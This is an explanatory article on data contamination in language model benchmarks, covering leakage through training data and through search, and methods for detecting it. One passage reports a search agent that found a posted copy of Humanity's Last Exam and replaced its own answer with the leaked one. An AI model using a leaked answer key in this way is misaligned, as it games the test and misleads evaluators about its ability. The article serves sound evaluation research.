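# Data leakage in zero-shot and few-shot tests of language models, and the use of dated search cutoffs to block it

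## What it means for a test answer to leak to a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Researchers then test what the model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. Many benchmarks are on the public web with their answers, so a model can encounter an answer by accident, either in its training data or, with newer models, in pages it looks up while working on a question. It can then return that answer without doing the work the question was meant to require. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, answers or close variants of them reach the model before or during the test.

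A benchmark score is useful as evidence of a more general ability. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, since that decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, and care little how it does on one particular mathematics benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use "construct validity", a term from psychological testing, for the strength of the link between score and ability. One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems used to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model gives a short answer to each problem, which is marked correct if it exactly matches the stored answer.

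Exact matching is easy to run and objective, and 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use it at least in part. But it gives full marks to a remembered answer, so a leak can make a score stop reflecting ability without any visible sign in the score itself. Leaks are more likely when a benchmark reuses material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, as 38.2% of those in the review do, because that material has had more time to enter training data.

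### What zero-shot and few-shot tests assume

In a zero-shot test, the prompt (the text given to the model) contains an instruction and the question but no solved examples. In a few-shot test, it also contains some solved examples of the same task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined these terms in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Their few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit, and the model's weights stayed fixed. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly in the zero-shot test and 71.2% in the few-shot test.

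These definitions count the examples in the prompt, not those in the training data. Brown and colleagues intended this, so that the terms would leave open whether a model learns the task on the spot or recognises a pattern from training. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) interpret the terms more strictly. They hold that a zero-shot or few-shot test is meant for a model with no earlier exposure to the task. On their reading, a test is not zero-shot if the training data held a thousand solved examples, even if the prompt contains none.

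The stricter reading matters for leakage because it is how people usually understand a zero-shot score. Under this reading, training on a benchmark's practice examples also counts as exposure, though a milder kind than a leaked answer. Benchmarks often have a practice set, which developers may train on, and a separate test set, which they may not. Li and Flanigan call it test data contamination when the training data included the test questions and their answers, and task contamination when it included practice examples.

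Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (NLP is natural language processing), explain that the effect of a leak depends on what got into the training data. If the answers to the test set did, the experiment is void. If only the practice set did, researchers can still compare models that all trained on it, but they can no longer call the results zero-shot or few-shot. For example, OpenAI put part of GSM8K's practice set into the training data for GPT-4, so Sainz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's GSM8K score is not zero-shot. They also count lesser exposures as leaks, such as exposure to the guidelines that human annotators followed or the Wikipedia text from which someone later built a dataset.

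### Answering from the weights and answering from documents

A language model can draw on knowledge in its weights, which it recalls from training, and on text in its prompt, including any document that a search tool puts there. A test answer can leak into either.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested how well a model could answer questions using only what was stored in its weights. They took T5, a Google model that had learned by filling gaps in sentences, and trained it further to answer questions. They then asked it things like when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born, without giving it any documents. They named this closed-book question answering, after exams taken without notes. The version with about 11 billion weights answered 50.1% of TriviaQA's test questions correctly, and the version with 220 million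 answered 29.1%.

In the retrieval-augmented condition, the model gets documents, or searches for them, before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a retriever scored the passages and selected the best few, and a second model wrote an answer from the question and those passages. The system could also draw on knowledge stored in its weights. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it got 11.8% right in cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A retrieval-augmented score therefore combines recall from the weights with reading of the documents, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

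Language models, at least small ones, answer much more reliably from text in the prompt than from what they recall from training. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models whose training data is public. All of them became far more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from their own training data. The relative gain was smaller for the larger models because they recalled more without the passage.

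The system of Lewis and colleagues retrieved text from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which could not contain anything from 2019. A search agent issues its own searches and opens pages over many steps before it answers. It usually does this on the live web, where it can find pages posted the same day.

How many tries the model gets also affects the score. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts at each question, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this quantity over all questions:

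pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random are all wrong. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92. Codex, the programming model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. They note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle pick the best of the k answers.

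Pass@10 counts a question as solved if any of ten attempts is correct, so a leak in one attempt can be enough. Suppose a search agent has a one-in-ten chance of finding a page with the answer on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it will find the page at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time.

### Four benchmarks that recur

- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects, and its organisers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* a further private set that they hold back.
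- GPQA has 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with full web access scored 34% and experts 65%; its hardest 198 questions make up GPQA Diamond.
- SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, has 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each.
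- BrowseComp has 1,266 questions for search agents, with answers that are hard to find and, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains, short and easy to check.

HLE's organisers asked contributors for "non-searchable" questions, and GPQA's full name includes the phrase "Google-Proof". Both descriptions refer to the web before the benchmark appeared on it. Once a page contains the questions and their answers, searching for a question's wording may be enough to find the answer.

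### One question, two routes

An invented benchmark might include the question "How many steps did the keeper of Carrow Point lighthouse climb in 1911?" A solver has to find an old survey, which gives 217 steps to the lamp, and the keeper's log, which records two climbs a day and twelve days of leave. Multiplying 217 steps by 2 climbs a day and 353 working days gives 153,202. The benchmark's creators post the question and answer on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

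One way an answer can leak is through training. Suppose a developer's crawler copies the Hugging Face page along with billions of others, and the page goes into the training data of a model called Alder. Alder is trained to predict the text in that data, so 153,202 becomes a likely continuation of the question's wording. Months later, an evaluator gives Alder the question closed-book. Alder answers 153,202, and the grader marks it correct. Alder did not use the survey or the log, and nothing in the transcript shows that the answer came from the training data.

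Roberts and colleagues point out that training does not guarantee that a model will learn any given fact, and a model may be unable to recall anything from a page that appears once among trillions of words. Finding the page in the training data therefore shows that a leak was possible, but not that it changed the answer.

Sainz and colleagues describe how test questions can also enter training data through the evaluation itself. An evaluator who runs a benchmark through a company's online service sends the company the questions, and the company may train its next model on what users typed.

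The other way an answer can leak is through search. Birch is a model whose training data ends before anyone had posted the benchmark, so it cannot have seen the page in training. An evaluator gives it a search tool. Birch looks up the lighthouse, and the results include the survey, the log and someone's copy of the dataset. It opens the copy, finds the question with the answer underneath, and reports that answer.

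Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, named this search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They say it occurs when retrieved material contains clues to an answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". This definition sensibly excludes the survey and the log, which also help Birch, because finding them is part of what the question tests. It does cover the copied dataset, which lets Birch answer without them.

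Nor is the scenario far-fetched. Han and colleagues, who found copies of the test data among the sources for roughly 3% of questions on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA, print a case from Sonar Deep Research, a search agent from the company Perplexity. The agent had worked out its own answer to an HLE question. It then came across a copy of HLE on Hugging Face, compared the two answers, and went with the one from the copy. (Its own was wrong.)

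The two routes call for different remedies. Turning off search stops Birch from opening the page but doesn't help with Alder, which has the answer in its weights. An evaluator who keeps the agent's log can at least check for a leak through search by looking at which pages the agent opened. If Alder also has a search tool, it may get the same number from both its weights and the page.

### The dates that decide which route is open

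Six dates settle most of what can leak in a given test.

| Date | What it marks | In the lighthouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | The date up to which the developer says the model's training data runs | Alder: 30 June 2025. Birch: 31 December 2024 |
| Release | The day the model becomes available | Alder: November 2025. Birch: May 2025 |
| Benchmark publication | The day the questions go online | 1 March 2025 |
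| Answer becomes public | The first day on which someone could read the answer, or the facts that fix it | Survey and log: 2009. The number 153,202: 1 March 2025 |
| Search cutoff | A date set by the evaluator, after which no web material should reach the model during the test | 28 February 2025 |
| Day of the test | The day the evaluator runs the model | 10 February 2026 |

To check for leakage through training, one compares the benchmark's publication date with the model's knowledge cutoff. Alder's cutoff falls four months after publication, so its training data may include the page, while Birch's falls two months before. Birch was released after the benchmark was published, so using its release date instead would wrongly suggest a possible leak. In real models, the gap between cutoff and release can be long. Li and Flanigan list a version of GPT-3.5 with training data up to September 2021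 and a release in March 2023, a year and a half later.

A test can also leak before it is published. Li and Flanigan noticed that later GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on the FOMC dataset, which came out after the models' training data supposedly ended. The dataset's creators had tried their material on GPT-3 models while preparing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used those inputs to update the models.

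Whether an answer can leak through search depends on the date of the test, unless the evaluator sets a search cutoff. By February 2026 the Carrow Point page had been online for nearly a year, and either model could have opened it. A cutoff of 28 February 2025 is meant to show the models the web as it was before the page existed. Han and colleagues likewise set their cutoff one day before each benchmark's release.

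The date an answer becomes public matters because what counts as cheating depends on the test. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, so its facts are supposed to be in the training data. Wei and colleagues required every question to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that models with different knowledge cutoffs could be compared fairly. A copy of SimpleQA's own questions and answers would spoil the test. A backtest is much easier to spoil, because the model must forecast a past event using only information available before it happened. If the question is who will win an election, the answer becomes public on election night, and from then on a news report of the result spoils the test as thoroughly as a copy of the answer key.

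## How training data lets a model answer without looking anything up

Alder, the invented model in the lighthouse example, may have trained on the exact text of the Carrow Point question. Training data can also contain a test in forms that look quite different from the original.

| Form | What the training data might contain |
|---|---|
| Exact item | The question with its answer, 153,202, copied from Hugging Face |
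| Paraphrase | "In 1911, what number of stairs did Carrow Point's lighthouse keeper go up?", with the answer |
| Translation | The question and answer in Arabic |
| Source document | The survey and the keeper's log, without the question |
| Same task | Other puzzles about steps, climbs and working days, with solutions |

Exact copies get through even when developers filter for them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. One of the datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. (The team has since fixed the error.)

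Paraphrases often come from the developers themselves, who have language models rewrite practice questions to get more training material. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the developers of its model, Soofi S, meant to paraphrase only the practice sets of 25 benchmarks but accidentally included material derived from GPQA because they picked the sets by name. They tracked benchmark scores throughout the annealing phase, a late stage of training, but didn't notice the problem because the scores rose slowly, which looked like ordinary progress.

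Training on paraphrased test questions can greatly raise a model's score on the original test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded test questions. Its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on the original GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on the original MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. These are worst cases, since the model went through the reworded MMLU questions 16 times in training.

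Training on translated questions can help almost as much. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on MMLU questions translated into Chinese, it scored 80.9%. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found smaller gains with Arabic. They trained four small models on Arabic versions of MMLU's test questions and tested them in English. All four improved, with Mistral-7B rising from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen3-1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. The models did not improve consistently on XQuAD, where the prompt includes the passage that contains the answer, so a model has less need to remember anything.

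Source documents are harder to judge, because they are supposed to be in the training data for a test of factual knowledge, but in other tests they give away part of the answer. Sainz and colleagues mention MultiCoNER 2, a test of finding names in text, built from Wikipedia links. Wikipedia's link markup already shows where many of the names begin and end.

Training on other examples of a task can raise a model's score nearly as much as training on the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half. Training on reworded copies had much the same effect, but training on texts that only resembled MuSR questions did almost nothing. Olmo 3's score on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat, though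 this is weak evidence because the score was close to chance. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark, including questions it never trained on, but not at similar benchmarks.

They also estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in Olmo 3's data duplicated the substance of some test question. Training with duplicates at this realistic rate still raised scores on the untouched MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points.

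### Storing an answer and using it

A model can store an answer without using it. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) distinguished storing from using in an experiment with BERT, an early Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. Their main task was SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of a film-review sentence on a five-point scale. They mixed SST-5's practice set and half of its test set, with labels, into Wikipedia text and trained BERT on the mixture. They then trained it further on the practice set alone, the usual step before using BERT for a task.

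This gave them two measures, each a difference between the test items that were in the mixture and those that were not:

- Memorization is the difference in how often BERT fills in the correct label when the label is hidden, measured before the further training.
- Exploitation is the difference in accuracy on the task itself, measured after it.

With 200 copies of the data in the mixture, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was 15 points and exploitation less than 1, so BERT had stored some of the labels but they made practically no difference to its score.

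Items placed in the first third of training produced up to 17 points of exploitation. Items placed at the end produced none, although their memorization stayed fairly high. BERT is much smaller than current models. Magar and Schwartz also cite evidence that models of its type memorize about a tenth as much as models trained to predict the next word, so exploitation could well be higher in next-word models.

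Larger models also appear to benefit from having test items in their training data. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the training data of two model families for text from 13 benchmarks. They estimated the gain from contamination by subtracting a model's accuracy on the items without a match from its accuracy on the whole benchmark. For the largest Llama 1 model, the gain was 18 points on HumanEval, which contains programming problems, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks. On two other benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, up to about half of the items had matches, but there was no measurable gain. The method is correlational, so some of the large gains could be because the matched items were easier to begin with.

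### Zero-shot scores on old and new datasets

Stored test answers undermine zero-shot and few-shot claims. On the stricter reading of those terms, solved examples of the task in the training data also undermine these claims, because the score then measures performance after training on the task.

Li and Flanigan used dates to look for this effect in 2023. They ran 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to LLaMA and its offshoots, on 16 classification datasets, which made 192 model-dataset pairs. In 136 pairs the dataset came out before the developer collected the model's training data, and in 56 it came out afterwards. For each pair they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets, both zero-shot and few-shot.

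They then asked the models to write out practice examples for each task, and excluded the newer pairs in which the model could write them. That left 51 pairs with no sign of exposure. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

Li and Flanigan tested whether newer datasets are simply harder. They excluded tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K, then trained a conventional model on each remaining task and measured its accuracy. Accuracy was unrelated to the dataset's age.

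Their other evidence is less convincing. Alpaca is a LLaMA model with extra training in following instructions. The extra training data included eight examples of SST-2, a sentiment task, and Alpaca beat LLaMA by 14.6 points on that task. But it also beat LLaMA by 24.2 points on CREPE, a dataset for which they found no examples. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, the models that reproduced more of the dataset exactly also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.88. Some of that correlation would appear anyway if stronger models are better at both.

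The study's models were trained on data collected between 2019 and 2022, so their near-total failure on unexposed tasks is weak evidence of what later models can do. The suspicion behind the study has held up better. In their MuSR experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues added the examples, measured the change, and showed directly that practice on a benchmark's other questions raises the score.

### GSM1k, a rewritten test

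Researchers can also check for contamination by writing a new test as similar as possible to the old one and seeing whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Scale AI paid people to write new word problems without help from any language model. The researchers matched the new problems to the old in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept 1,205 as a test called GSM1k.

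Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k works only if the two sets are equally hard, and three checks suggest that they are. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

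Some newer models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed hardly any. Even the models with large drops could do the arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked test questions explain the whole drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose published training data contained a few GSM8K items, showed almost no drop. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, for example by collecting similar problems or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best.

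Later work makes the absence of a drop harder to interpret. If training on half of MuSR helps as much with the other half, training on GSM8K might also help with GSM1k, since the new problems closely imitate the old ones. A contaminated model could then do well on both. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that the leading models were simply good at arithmetic, but their comparison cannot rule out contamination.

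A drop in score can also mislead, particularly in simpler versions of this test that only reword existing questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording changes results in both directions. A model that fails on a new wording may just be sensitive to phrasing.

### Searching the training text

The most direct test is to search the training data for the benchmark. Developers usually search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. With n = 8 and whole words, a check of the lighthouse question goes like this:

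1. Put the question in lower case and remove the punctuation, which leaves 13 words: "how many steps did the keeper of carrow point lighthouse climb in 1911".
2. List every run of eight consecutive words. There are six, the last being "keeper of carrow point lighthouse climb in 1911".
3. Look up each run in the training documents. The copied Hugging Face page matches all six.
4. Work out what share of the question's words fall inside a match, and flag the question if the share exceeds a threshold. A page with only the first ten words would give 10/13, or 77%.

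The paraphrase in the table is "In 1911, what number of stairs did Carrow Point's lighthouse keeper go up?" The longest run of words it shares with the original is "in 1911", so the check finds no match, although the page reveals the answer just as completely. Yang and colleagues got a GSM8K problem past a 10-gram check with similar changes, such as replacing "lay 16 eggs per day" with "produce 16 eggs each day".

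Searching for shorter runs of matching words finds more contamination but also raises false alarms. An article that mentions "the keeper of Carrow Point lighthouse" shares six words with the question, so a 5-gram check would match it and an 8-gram check would not. Singh and colleagues found that checks with n above 8 missed contamination that affected scores. The most reliable of their four scoring rules counted only the longest match, because short matches scattered across unrelated documents are weak evidence of contamination. Stock phrases in maths problems caused false alarms, and answer options can too. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that match because both offer the same four combinations of "True" and "False".

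Developers also define a match differently. OpenAI used runs of up to 13 words for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, so published contamination rates are not comparable.

The method is still in use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from November, describes scanning all the model's training data for 8-gram matches with 208 benchmarks, then removing the matches for the 18 benchmarks it reports. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. According to the report, the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

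Some developers now also use a language model to check training data for leaked benchmark questions. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers shortlisted the training samples most similar to each benchmark question, then had a model decide which ones copied the question, paraphrased it or gave away the answer. They removed about 0.09% of the samples from the later stages of training, but those samples matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions they checked. A low share of contaminated documents is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

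Spiesberger and colleagues also used a judge, and counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The MBPP figure needs some caution because one of the exercises is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which is textbook code that any large body of programs would be expected to contain. Whether that counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure.

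All these searches require the training data, which most developers keep private. Without it, an evaluator has to look for traces in the model.

### Does the model favour the original order?

A benchmark is usually stored as a file with its questions in a particular order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

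A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the test works with the logarithm of that probability. Oren and colleagues cut the file into about 50 segments. For each segment they compute

s = log p(original order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

where the average covers about 50 random shuffles of the questions in that segment. If the model never trained on the file, s should average zero across the segments. If the average is clearly above zero, the test flags the benchmark. The chance of a false alarm is whatever the evaluator sets in advance, say 1 in 1,000, which is a guarantee that most other tests lack.

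To check how well a contamination test worked, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text with ten small test sets mixed in. The contamination test detected every set that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. The researchers then ran it on four public models and found little evidence of contamination.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports the opposite for multilingual benchmarks, where the same test flagged all but one of the 7-billion-weight models tried. But the guarantee holds only if the original order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues warn that a model may favour some orders regardless of its training, such as those that put near-identical examples side by side. If a benchmark's file groups related questions, the test could flag a model because of that grouping.

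The test requires the model's probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, so it cannot be run on a service that returns only written answers. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the test detects a dataset only as a file. It misses paraphrases, differently formatted copies, and questions scattered one by one across the web, because these leave no trace of the order.

### Completing half-shown questions

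The completion test needs less access, because the evaluator only has to enter raw text and read the continuation. The evaluator gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it produces the rest. If Alder continues "How many steps did the keeper of" with "Carrow Point lighthouse climb in 1911", it has almost certainly trained on the question.

In November, Anand (2026, *How Much Is Left Matters*) measured how often this test goes wrong. Anand ran seven open models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, so any completion of them that the test labels memorized is a false alarm.

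No model completed an AIME problem exactly when given the first 40% or 60% of its text. Given the first 80%, the models did so 8.6% of the time overall and 6.2% of the time on the 2026 problems. This happened because AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80%. A looser criterion, which accepts a continuation that largely overlaps with the real one, gave some false positives even at 60%.

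The length of the remainder strongly affected the flag rate on MATH-500 too. Under the looser criterion, one Qwen2.5 model was flagged on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words left, and on 5.5% of those with at least 25. Anand suggests comparing models from different families on the same problem. If unrelated models can also finish it, the ending is probably just predictable. At 60%, this comparison cut the Qwen2.5 model's flags from 22.6% of problems to 11.4%, while models from the other families were still flagged on at most 1.6%. Qwen2.5 does seem to have memorized some problems, but only about half of those first flagged.

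The completion test may also miss contamination. Earlier work cited by Anand found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 questions exactly when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek trained that model further to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completed only 2.6%. The later model may have lost the ability to recite the questions but still benefit from having seen them. Anand describes the result as consistent with a missed detection, but not proof of one.

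Li and Flanigan's version, which asks a model to write examples of a task, has the same weakness. Alpaca's training data contained examples of two of their tasks, but it did not produce any when asked. Vicuna, also built on LLaMA, did produce examples of a task that their search of its training data had missed.

### Membership inference

Membership inference estimates whether a text was in the training data from how confidently the model predicts it. One common method averages the log-probabilities of the least probable words in the text, on the theory that a model trained on the text will give few of its words very low probabilities. Like the order test, it needs the model's probabilities.

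Tests of whether a text was in the training data work badly on large language models. Researchers usually score such a test by the probability that it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Braun reviews tests on models of up to 12 billion weights in which both groups of texts came from the same source, and the scores were barely above 0.5. The tests do poorly because the training set is enormous, most texts appear in training only about once, and near-copies make it unclear which texts count as outside the training data.

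Some published results look much better, but many of them compare older texts from the training data with newer texts from after the cutoff, and the two groups differ in topic and style. Braun cites a study in which a classifier did well on such comparisons without using the language model.

The method fails to detect leakage through translated data. Abbas and colleagues applied a refined version to their Arabic-trained models, and it scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on English MMLU, with no useful signal for any model. They also hid one of the wrong answer options and checked whether the model remembered its original position. That worked for Llama at higher doses but not reliably for the others. They propose instead to check whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Agreement generally rose with exposure, but Mistral, which gained the most on MMLU, showed only a modest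 change. A model can also answer consistently for reasons other than leakage.

Pooling weak signals over a whole dataset is statistically easier than judging one text. But benchmarks are small, and models usually go through several more stages of training before release. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested pooled methods under these conditions and found that the signals became less stable and harder to interpret on specialized datasets.

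### Reading the model's internal activations

When a model's output gives too little evidence of contamination, researchers with access to its weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined which digit a model favours at each successive layer when it is about to answer a maths problem. On contaminated problems, the model tended to settle on an answer in earlier layers. For one Qwen2.5 model, a small classifier trained on these patterns flagged 63.1% of contaminated problems after they were reworded, while a completion test flagged 16.7%. The classifier flagged only 20.0% after the problems were translated into French.

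He et al. labeled a problem contaminated if the model could complete it exactly, and took most of their clean problems from other benchmarks, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the benchmarks apart. In their most informative test, they deliberately trained a model on a set of problems. After the heaviest training, the model could complete 78.5% of the set exactly. The classifier flagged 45.1% of the set, so it missed more than half of the problems the model had trained on.

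Braun tried to separate a model's familiarity with a text from the effects of style and topic. The method trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish suspect questions from comparable clean ones, then subtracts the separation expected from surface differences. It did well in simulations, but on real models the correction varied more than the chance fluctuations Braun was testing against. One result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction. The method detected no signal even in models that researchers had contaminated on purpose. Braun leaves open whether language models carry any general internal sign of familiarity with a text.

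### Why closed models are hard to clear

An outsider who tests a closed model cannot search its training data or read its activations. If the service returns only text, the outsider also cannot use the order test or membership inference, but can still use completion tests, rewritten tests and comparisons of dates. The developer can search the data, but outsiders have to trust the developer's filter, and the common filters miss paraphrases.

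Benchmark creators can make contamination easier to detect by changing the questions before release. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) reword the questions so that their word choices follow a secret statistical pattern. A model that trains on them picks up a slight bias towards that pattern. In small models, a test for this bias could detect contamination that had raised a score by 5 points, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. The method doesn't help with benchmarks already in circulation, and the company behind a closed model would have to run the test itself.

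If a closed model can complete a long, unpredictable question, that is good evidence that it trained on the question, but failing to complete it is much weaker evidence that the model didn't. Anand cites work in which a brief round of reinforcement learning, a common last stage of training, hid the traces that detectors look for. In the Arabic experiment, Mistral gained 11 points on English questions it had seen only in translation. This is evidence against what Sainz and colleagues speculated in 2023, that a model unable to recite a benchmark might get no advantage from having trained on it. An outsider can therefore sometimes show that a closed model trained on a benchmark, but can confidently rule it out only for questions written after the model's training ended.

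## Comparing scores with and without search

An evaluator who cannot see a model's training data can still measure how much of a test the model gets right without looking anything up, usually by running the test once with search and once without. If Alder answers 153,202 with search turned off, it must have recalled the number, worked it out from other information in its weights, or guessed. Han and colleagues included a run without search for the same reason.

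A full comparison has three runs:

1. Choose the model, the questions, the number of attempts at each question and the marking rule, and keep all of these fixed.
2. Run the test closed-book. The share of questions the model gets right is C.
3. Run it with search, changing the prompt only to explain the tool. The share right is R.
4. Take out every document that supports a correct answer, leave the other documents in place, and run the test with search again. The share right is B, for blocked.

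The blocked run requires a fixed collection of documents in which someone has marked the ones that support each answer, because nobody could find all of them on the live web.

The gain from search is R − C. A model that already scores 90% closed-book can gain at most 10 points, so it also helps to divide the gain by the room for improvement:

share of remaining questions recovered = (R − C) / (1 − C)

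If a model scores 40% without search and 60% with it, the gain is 20 percentage points, or a third of the questions it missed without search.

B measures how well the model does when search returns nothing useful. A model that ignored the useless documents would answer from what it already knew, so B would be close to C. If B is well below C, something about the search run made the model miss questions it could otherwise answer. If B is well above C, some supporting documents were probably still in the collection, or the model benefited from extra time to reason.

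### What the averages hide

Comparing the two runs question by question gives four possible outcomes, with a, b, c and d as the share of questions in each:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | a | b |
| Wrong closed-book | c | d |

Here C = a + b and R = a + c, so the gain, R − C, is c − b. This is the number of questions the model gets right only with search minus the number it gets right only without search.

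Two more invented models, Cedar and Elm, both get 40 of 100 questions right closed-book and 60 with search. Cedar keeps all 40 of its correct closed-book answers and adds 20. Elm keeps only 15 of its 40 and adds 45. C and R are the same for both models, even though Elm is much better at finding new answers and much worse at keeping the ones it already had right.

The formula for the share recovered gives a third in both cases, although Elm recovered 45 of the 60 questions it had missed, or 75%. The formula is exact only when b is zero, and otherwise underestimates the share. An evaluator who has the individual results should use c / (1 − C) instead.

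The gain is also less certain when many answers change in both directions. Its standard error on n questions is √((b + c − (c − b)²) / n), which is 4 points for Cedar and 8 for Elm.

### A higher total with a smaller gain

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper from May, includes all three runs. Its researchers gave every model the same search tools and four attempts at each question, and mostly scored the runs by pass@4. Two openly available Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did as follows on BrowseComp:

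| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, C | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| With search, R | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Gain, R − C | 28.5 points | 49.4 points |
| (R − C) / (1 − C) | 51% | 62% |

MiniMax has the higher total, but it gained far less from searching. BrowseComp is supposed to test how well an agent finds information, yet ranking by R puts MiniMax first, even though it got more of its score without search than the other model did.

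In this example, which model has the higher total depends on how one counts the attempts. By avg@4, the average score over the four attempts, DeepSeek is slightly ahead with search, at 61.4% against 60.4%.

The averages also don't show how many questions each model solved only by searching. That share could be between 28.5% and 55.5% of the benchmark for MiniMax and between 49.4% and 69.8% for DeepSeek, depending on how many questions each model answered correctly closed-book but missed with search. Because the ranges overlap, the question-by-question results are needed to tell which model solved more questions this way.

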